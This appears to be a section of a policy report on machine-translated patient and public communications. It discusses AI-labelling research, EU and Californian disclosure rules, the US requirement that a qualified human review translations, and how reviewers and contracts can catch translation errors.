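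*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier et al., 2025) surveyed 1,455 patients of an American health system about replies to questions that patients might send their doctor. Respondents preferred AI drafts to human ones by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by about 0.1 points compared with telling them nothing, though most were satisfied either way.

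A larger drop appeared with medical advice. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, changing only whether they were attributed to a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI had been involved, even if a doctor had used it. If the same is true of translation, a page labelled "machine translated, checked by a qualified translator" might lose some trust that it deserves.

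In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy proposal, labelled as the work of an AI, as the work of a human expert, or not at all. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

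Readers also can't use a label to tell a correct text from a wrong one. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people somewhat more skeptical of it, whether it was true or false.

These participants had nothing at stake, and they could read the text in their own language. A parent with a sick child has much more reason to check, but may have no other source to check against. The museum visitors in the study by Xiao and colleagues knew that software had translated the messages, and those who couldn't judge the translations often relied on them anyway.

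A label that made readers distrust machine translation in general would help on Somali pages but do harm on Spanish ones. On the invented figures used earlier, an unreviewed Spanish passage is worth $56.50 more to everyone than an English one. If the label led one Spanish reader in ten to ignore the page, the loss would average $5.65 a passage, more than the $3.50 of harm the errors cause. An unreviewed Somali passage is worth only $14, so losing one reader in ten would cost $1.40. If the other nine avoided even a tenth of the harm by asking somebody, they would save about $4, more than the loss.

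### Four designs, and the language they are in

| What the hospital prints | Cost to the hospital | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine translated" | Almost nothing | Readers who have somebody to ask | The same for good and bad languages |
| An error rate for that language | A graded test, repeated after updates | Readers, journalists and the hospital's own managers | Graders disagree, and the figure dates quickly |
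| The reviewer's name | A review, about $24 a page | Readers, the hospital and a court | A rushed reviewer can still sign |
| The English original alongside | A longer page | Relatives, pharmacists, interpreters and the next doctor | Gives no warning |

Stating the error rate fixes the problem of using one label for every language. A Spanish reader would learn that the software made harmful errors about as often as professionals did, which might reassure them. On Seattle's figures, the Somali page would need a line such as "in our last test, 92 of every 100 passages in this language had an error that could affect care". No hospital would want to hand that to a parent. It would pay for a review, buy better software or go back to English, so the label would mainly influence managers' decisions.

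It is hard to agree on the figure because published tests of Chinese give such different results. A hospital that could choose its own test would quote the lowest number. A health department could run one test per product and language and require every hospital to quote the result, at little cost per page.

A reviewer's name is the only one of the four that a hospital can't honestly print without checking the page. It also puts the translator's reputation at stake. Families would recognize a missing name as a bad sign only if every hospital had to print either a name or "nobody has checked this translation".

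Printing the English alongside the translation takes one more sheet of paper and is probably worth doing whatever else the hospital chooses. A relative who reads both languages could spot a changed dose in seconds, and even a reader with no English might notice that one side has a "2" where the other has a "½". A telephone interpreter could also use the original, as could a lawyer if something went wrong. In the London trial, a consent form in both languages worked much better than the English form alone.

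Any warning has to be in a language the patient reads. An English disclaimer added by the hospital's record system would warn staff but not a patient who can't read English, and a machine-translated disclaimer could itself be wrong. Because the disclaimer is the same on every page, a hospital can have a professional translate it once into each language. Translation firms in Washington State typically charge a minimum of $24, so twenty languages would cost about $480.

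### The European Union's rule

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets out when people must be told that AI is involved. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains, it left nearly all of Article 50 unchanged. The exception is that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the required invisible marks to AI-generated content. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says the extra time does not apply to the other transparency duties.

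Most of the article doesn't apply to translation. Developers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list automated translation tools among the systems that don't interact directly, though the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. They also exclude cases where a person passes on the AI's output, as a nurse does with a printed page. A patient who types questions in Arabic to a hospital's chatbot must therefore be told that it is AI, but a patient who gets a machine-translated letter doesn't have to be told that AI translated it.

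Developers must also mark AI-generated text so that other software can detect it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary, confirms that translations are exempt. The European Commission groups them with spelling corrections as minor changes that don't change the meaning. That is true of a good translation, but a bad one can turn "Strict non-weight bearing" into an instruction to put weight on the limb. Even if translations had to be marked, patients couldn't see the mark.

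The rule that matters here applies to buyers. An organisation that uses AI to produce text and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples of text that needs no label include a translated article "whereby the translation has undergone human review", which implies that an unreviewed translation does need one. Public health, public services and public safety all count as matters of public interest. If Virginia were in the EU, its health department would have had to label the Spanish vaccine page. A storm warning translated by AI would also need a label unless an official had properly reviewed the translation.

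Under the European Commission's standard, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to check at least the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system check the text isn't enough. If staff use AI to change the text substantially after the review, the exemption lapses. So an official who approves a flood warning in Dutch and then has software translate it into Turkish shouldn't be able to rely on that approval for the Turkish version.

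The rule does not cover a discharge page. The Commission counts a text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can access it, and it gives private professional correspondence as an example of unpublished text. A hospital in Hamburg could therefore send a family home with an unreviewed, unlabelled Arabic translation without breaking Article 50. Police have a separate exemption for text produced by AI that the law authorises them to use in detecting or preventing crime.

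Where the rule applies, readers must be able to see the label without special tools when they first encounter the text, and the organisation can't hide it in the terms of use. The label must also be easy for its audience to understand, which should mean Turkish on a Turkish notice. But according to a footnote about notices for children, the label should be in the country's official language, which would be Dutch in this example. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Anyone can complain to the national authority about an unlabelled translation without having to show that it did any harm.

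### California's rule on patient messages

California's law covers private messages to patients, which the EU's rules leave out. Assembly Bill 3030 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). AGORA's copy of the text, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, shows where the disclaimer must appear: prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, at the start and end of an audio message, and throughout an online chat or video. The patient must also get clear instructions for reaching a human being. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

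The law doesn't mention translation, but it defines generative AI as AI that can generate synthetic content, including text. That easily covers ChatGPT and arguably covers Google Translate. The disclaimer seems to be required because the software produced the Somali sentences that the parents read, although a hospital could argue that the software only converted instructions its doctor wrote.

The law also doesn't specify what language the disclaimer must be in. The disclaimer must indicate to the patient that AI generated the message, and an English one would not do that for a parent who reads only Somali. The contact instructions have the same problem, since a phone number is little use if the person who answers speaks only English and has no interpreter.

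The law sets no fine of its own. Hospitals and clinics that break it face the enforcement measures that already apply to licensed facilities, and the state's medical boards deal with individual doctors. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that the Medical Practice Act itself doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI. A newer law, AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, protects clinicians' power to overrule AI advice. Judging by the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), it leaves the disclaimer rule unchanged.

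### A label as the price of not checking

California also exempts reviewed messages, so in both places an organisation can avoid the label by having somebody check the text. A hospital will buy the review if the harm it would otherwise bear, plus the cost of the complaints, phone calls and embarrassment the label causes, exceeds the price of the review. For a hospital that bears a tenth of the harm, the label would have to cost about $6 a passage to make review worthwhile in Somali, $8.40 in Chinese and $10 in Spanish. The label therefore encourages review first in the languages where review does the most good, without anyone having to publish an error rate.

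The label may cost the hospital almost nothing, so it may give the hospital little reason to pay for a review. California's contact instructions probably do more than the disclaimer, because they bring in calls that staff have to answer. If one family in ten called and each call took $15 of staff and interpreter time, the label would cost the hospital $1.50 a page, against $24 for a review. The hospital would keep printing labels, though some families would get their dose confirmed by phone. On a public website, embarrassment can cost far more than $24, so the European exemption may persuade many public bodies to have their most visible pages checked.

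Organisations may also label everything. Under Proposition 65, another California law, businesses have put up warnings about cancer-causing chemicals in car parks, hotels and coffee shops, partly because a sign is cheaper than finding out whether they need one. A hospital that stamped every page "may contain AI-generated text" would face little risk from regulators, but patients would soon stop reading the stamp. A law could discourage this by forbidding the label on reviewed pages, or by requiring the reviewer's name instead.

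The exemption also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In California, the reviewer must be a health care provider licensed or certified under the part of state law that covers doctors, nurses and similar professions. The text doesn't require the provider to know the patient's language. A hospital might claim the exemption because a doctor approved the English and looked over a Somali translation the doctor couldn't read, although it is hard to see how anyone could have "read and reviewed" such a page. A professional medical translator who compared the two versions line by line but held no health care licence would not count, and the page would still have to carry the warning.

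## Rules that require a qualified person to check

A hospital can obey a labelling law and still give a family a machine translation that nobody has checked. A more direct remedy is to require someone who reads both languages to correct it. The United States has had such a rule for health care since July 2024.

### The American rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule under that section, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, lets a hospital use machine translation but requires a qualified human translator to review the result when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of the patient, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

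A discharge page that lists doses meets all of these conditions, though any one would be enough. An appointment reminder may meet none, but an appointment letter that tells a family not to feed a child before a scan may meet at least one.

A qualified translator must have proven skill in writing and understanding both languages and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality, but doesn't need a licence. A California hospital could therefore satisfy the federal rule with a medical translator's review and still have to print the state's AI disclaimer.

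The same regulation requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give every patient meaningful access, with language help that is free, accurate and timely. A hospital therefore can't always avoid the cost of review by using only English. For conversations, it has to offer a qualified interpreter, so a doctor who relies on an app instead is probably violating that requirement.

According to Slator, a translation trade publication, HHS said when explaining its earlier rules that automated translation was enough only if a qualified translator had reviewed and edited it. The 2024 version put this requirement in the regulation itself. It also applies to state health departments that take HHS money, so it would now cover a page like Virginia's vaccine advice. It doesn't apply to police forces or asylum offices.

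### Who enforces it

HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and first tries to get the hospital to comply voluntarily. If that fails, HHS can hold a hearing and cut off the hospital's federal funding, or refer the case to the Justice Department. It almost never cuts off funding, because that would hurt patients too. A hospital that ignores the rule until an investigator calls saves about $24 a page in the meantime, and usually only has to promise to comply in the future.

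Investigators may take a long time to respond. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) cites a report that the office had 91 investigators for more than 6,000 hospitals and 55 laws. The office's backlog of cases grew from 6,532 in autumn 2024 to 13,274 in May 2025. The Commission, an independent federal body, also heard about a Spanish-speaking patient in Philadelphia whose kidney specialist provided no interpreter, so she used Google Translate to follow the appointment. She complained and heard nothing for about seven months, until her lawyer followed up with the office. It eventually closed the case because the practice had shut down.

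The office still takes up communication cases. In September 2026, HHS announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the emergency care of a deaf patient (HHS, 2026). An older list, HHS's *Enforcement Success Stories Involving Persons with Limited English Proficiency*, includes a 2014 agreement with a rural Californian hospital. But there seems to be no published case of HHS enforcing the clause on machine translation.

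The rule probably has the most effect on hospitals that would have been careful anyway. Their lawyers read the regulations, and a malpractice lawyer could use a breach against them. Hospitals that provide no language help are harder to influence. The Commission cites a study of 2013 data in which about 35 per cent of American hospitals offered no language services.

### Federal policy since 2025

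In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that told federal agencies to plan for people who speak little English. The new order lets agencies keep their translations. The Justice Department then withdrew its 2002 guidance on language help, but reminded organisations with federal funding that refusing this help can still be evidence of discrimination.

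A July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi went further, committing the department to minimising "non-essential multilingual services", suspending the government's main website on the subject and promising new guidance within 180 days. It also encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate. The Commission's May 2026 report still describes the guidance as forthcoming, months after the deadline.

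Cuts to official translations can lead to more unchecked translations even if the review rule stays the same. According to a witness who wrote to the Commission, the Agriculture Department used to offer a poster on people's rights in over 50 languages and now offers it only in English and Spanish. An office that needs the poster in Somali has to pay for a translation the government had already bought, or run the English through free software.

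The review rule was still in force in late 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal.

The review rule's legal foundation is less secure than it was. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended liability for unintentional discrimination under its Title VI regulations, as the Justice Department had already done. The review rule belongs to section 1557, which has its own regulations, and the National Health Law Program argues in an explainer updated in December 2025 that section 1557 also covers unintentional discrimination. But section 1557's ban on national-origin discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital facing a penalty could argue that HHS cannot punish it for an unreviewed page unless the hospital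 meant to discriminate. No court seems to have decided this.

### Policies in courts and other governments

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in southern India, adopted a policy on AI for the state's district courts. It allows only approved tools and requires a qualified translator or a judge to verify any AI translation. The courts also have to record each use of AI and how they checked the output. Checking takes less extra work than in a hospital, because the judge usually reads both Malayalam and English and has to study the document anyway.

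A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 treats AI translation by federal agencies as "high-impact" when it is used for official communication in which the person's reply is legally binding. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them and have a person oversee them, though officials can grant waivers. The memorandum might cover an asylum interview that the government translates by machine, but it wouldn't cover a statement that an applicant translated on a tablet in detention.

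NHS England's 2018 guidance on interpreting in primary care advises against any use of tools such as Google Translate because nobody can vouch for the quality of the translations. Yet many British public service staff use Google Translate at work, and advising them not to does little if they have no equally quick alternative.

### What review adds, language by language

The trial by Brewster and colleagues is the most direct test of what these rules require. It compared raw ChatGPT-4o translations of English discharge texts with the same translations corrected by one linguist and with professional translations done from scratch by another. The team gave ChatGPT-4o a single simple prompt for each text, as a busy clinician might. The 42 raters didn't know who or what had produced each translation.

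The raw machine versions scored about the same as the professional ones in Spanish and Bengali, and lower in the other four languages. After review, the machine versions scored higher than the professional ones for overall quality in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish, and about the same in the other three. Only 5 per cent of ratings favoured the raw Armenian version.

The raters agreed with each other only moderately in every language except Armenian, so small differences in the scores mean little. The differences in time were much larger.

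| Language | Minutes to review the machine's draft | Minutes to translate from scratch | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% |
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% |

Reviewers spent more than twice as long on the good Spanish drafts as on the poor Somali ones. That adds to the suspicion that they left too many errors in the Somali, though the times may also reflect individual linguists' habits. So a hospital can't assume it will save 81 per cent in Somali.

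The times also leave out queues and paperwork, which probably account for most of the several days hospitals usually wait for a translation. Saving a linguist ten minutes makes translation cheaper, but the family will get the page before they leave only if a reviewer is available at that moment.

### Finding a reviewer in time

If each patient's instructions fill one page and a page takes about 23 minutes to review, a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day in other languages would need 38 hours of review a day, or about five full-time translators. It could hire them if all those patients spoke Spanish, but if it sees one Tigrinya-speaking family a week, it has to use an outside firm for that language.

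For some languages, very few people anywhere are qualified to check a translation. An official of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York told the Commission that interpreters for Quechua, Fulani, Uzbek and Sylheti can be extremely hard to find. Mixteco, which many Californian farm workers speak, has more than 50 variants, and speakers of one often can't understand another. Some indigenous languages have to be interpreted through Spanish, with one person for each step. A strict review rule would often leave speakers of such languages with no written translation, though machine translation into these languages is probably too poor for that to be a loss.

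HHS accepts that translating every document into every language may not be reasonable, and that a telephone interpreter may be enough. Telephone services offer more than 350 languages, although interpreters for less common ones may not be available at a given hour. Before the family leaves, the interpreter can read the English page aloud in their language while they record it on a phone. A recording is harder to consult than a written page, but it comes from someone who understood the English.

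Hospitals can also do much of the review in advance. Most of the instructions in the test by Martos and colleagues came entirely from templates. A professional could translate a 243-word template for about $41 per language, or about 4 cents per use if the hospital used it 1,000 times. Only the sentences a doctor writes for an individual child would then need same-day review. But those may be the most important, since a template is unlikely to include a child's own dose.

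HHS may also allow a translator to review a page after the hospital has sent it. According to McDermott's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of the December 2024 letter to health care providers, a translator has to review critical machine translations "as soon as practicable". If that lets a hospital send a page at 5 p.m. and have it reviewed by 9 the next morning, a family giving a medicine every six hours might give two or three wrong doses before anyone called them. That is much better than ten days of wrong doses, but it could be worse than an English page if the medicine is insulin. A hospital should therefore hold back pages where one mistake could do serious harm until a translator has reviewed them.

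### When reviewers stop reading

A translator who checks fluent drafts all day and finds nothing wrong with most of them will probably start to skim. Firms that pay by the word make this worse, because a translator earns more by reading faster. The rule requires a review but sets no standard for how thorough it must be.

Ivan Lopez and other researchers at Harvard and Stanford propose, as a safeguard, that translation software occasionally ask translators to justify leaving a passage unchanged, according to *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare*, Slator's summary of their September 2025 paper. Having to answer interrupts skimming, though a tired translator could type "looks fine" each time.

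A hospital could also test its reviewers by planting errors, as airport security systems do when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans. Translation software could change a dose in one draft out of 50, record whether the reviewer caught it, and restore the correct figure before anybody printed the page. The software would have to restore the dose very reliably. If reviewers caught only 60 of 100 planted errors, the hospital would know that a reviewer's signature was a weaker safeguard than it had thought.

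### Varying the duty by language and by risk

The federal rule already varies with the stakes, since it covers only critical, exacting or complex texts, but not with the language. A Spanish discharge page needs the same review as a Somali one, although the software makes far fewer serious errors in Spanish.

A rule that requires a qualified person to check every machine-translated page can take reviewers away from the patients who need them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of a hospital's 100 daily pages are in Spanish and 30 are in languages that the software handles badly. Reviewing them all costs $2,400. If the hospital will spend only $720 and reviews pages as they arrive, it will check 30 pages, only about nine of them in the languages with the most errors. If the law let it skip Spanish, $720 would pay to check all 30 pages in those languages.

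Lopez and colleagues advise hospitals to begin with the languages and document types that AI translates consistently well. In their example, a routine discharge summary in Spanish can probably go through AI, but a Korean consent form for surgery may not be suitable. They would test the software on old documents, run a small pilot, and then have translators regularly grade a sample of the output. They still want translators involved. Brewster and colleagues come closer to relaxing the duty to have a qualified person check, because they propose allowing unreviewed translation of low-risk messages in well-tested languages.

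A law that varied with both could work as follows.

| Document | Current federal rule | Duty that depends on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple appointment reminder | Probably no review | No review in languages that pass |
| Discharge page in a language that passes | Review | Review of a sample afterwards |
| Discharge page in a language that fails, or that nobody has tested | Review | Review |
| Consent form for surgery | Review | Review in every language |

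Deciding which languages pass is difficult because published tests disagree so much about Chinese. If graders find no harmful page in 300, the true rate of harmful pages is very likely below 1 per cent. At $24 a page, grading 300 pages would cost about $7,200 for each language and each major version of the software. That is a lot for one clinic but very little for a developer, which could pay independent graders and let every hospital use the result. Requiring review only until a product passes would also let the duty relax without a new regulation if, for example, a 2027 model translated Somali well.

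Advocates for patients have reasons to distrust such flexibility. For years the government used a four-factor test to decide how much language help an organisation owed: how many people needed it, how often they came, how important the service was, and what the help would cost. Joann Lee of the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that the test gave organisations an "out", because they could say the help was too expensive. HHS left the test out of its 2016 rule, restored it in 2020 and dropped it again in 2024.

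The four-factor test also suits machine translation poorly, because it reduces the duty where speakers are few, and the software tends to be worst in those languages. A duty that depended on measured accuracy would be strictest there. But if hospitals or developers ran their own tests, they could still use the results as an "out", and the Office for Civil Rights, with 13,000 cases waiting, cannot check them. Until some outside body can run the tests, the uniform rule is probably safer, even though it wastes money on checking Spanish translations.

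### Conditions in contracts, and reports of errors

Buyers can also get some of the benefit of review through their contracts. A hospital or state could refuse to buy translation software unless the developer publishes test results for each language, gives notice before changing the model, and lets the buyer switch off languages that fail. The buyer could also require the software to save every original and translation, and to hold a critical page until a translator releases it. Developers would have to build these features once, and a state purchasing contract could extend them to hundreds of public bodies. These conditions don't cover staff who use a free app.

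Buyers should also check the reviewers' skills. The Commission describes a survey of 49 state and territorial agencies that run America's food assistance programme. About a quarter of them did not evaluate the qualifications of their interpreters and translators.

Small changes to the software that staff already use can also help. One emergency department added an icon to its patient-tracking board to show who might need language help, and a form that staff could complete in a few clicks. Documented, appropriate use of interpreters rose from 35.7 to 64.5 per cent. Some of the increase may be better record-keeping, but records also help when somebody later has to find out which pages a machine translated.

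Error reports are easy to collect, but patients can't be the main source. The Agriculture Department received 6,800 civil-rights complaints between 2019 and 2024, and only 12 were about language access. The Commission takes the low number as a good sign, but notes that language barriers can stop people from complaining. A low count is even less reassuring for machine translation, since readers usually can't see the errors.

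Interpreters are better placed to report errors, because they often meet the family again at the next appointment and can compare the two pages. In 2014, Massachusetts General Hospital recommended that hospitals train interpreters and frontline staff to report medical errors and give them a system for doing so. Kerala's courts must report any errors they notice in AI output, and the reports go to the High Court's IT department, which gives one office a chance to spot recurring mistakes.

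Hospitals can also look for errors without waiting for a report. A hospital that reviewed five of its 100 daily pages after sending them would spend $120 a day, instead of $2,400 to review them all, and would have about 150 graded pages within a month. It would soon learn that its Somali translations were bad and could start reviewing every Somali page before sending it. When a sampled page contained a wrong dose, the hospital could call that family, but it would not know which of the other 95 families to call.
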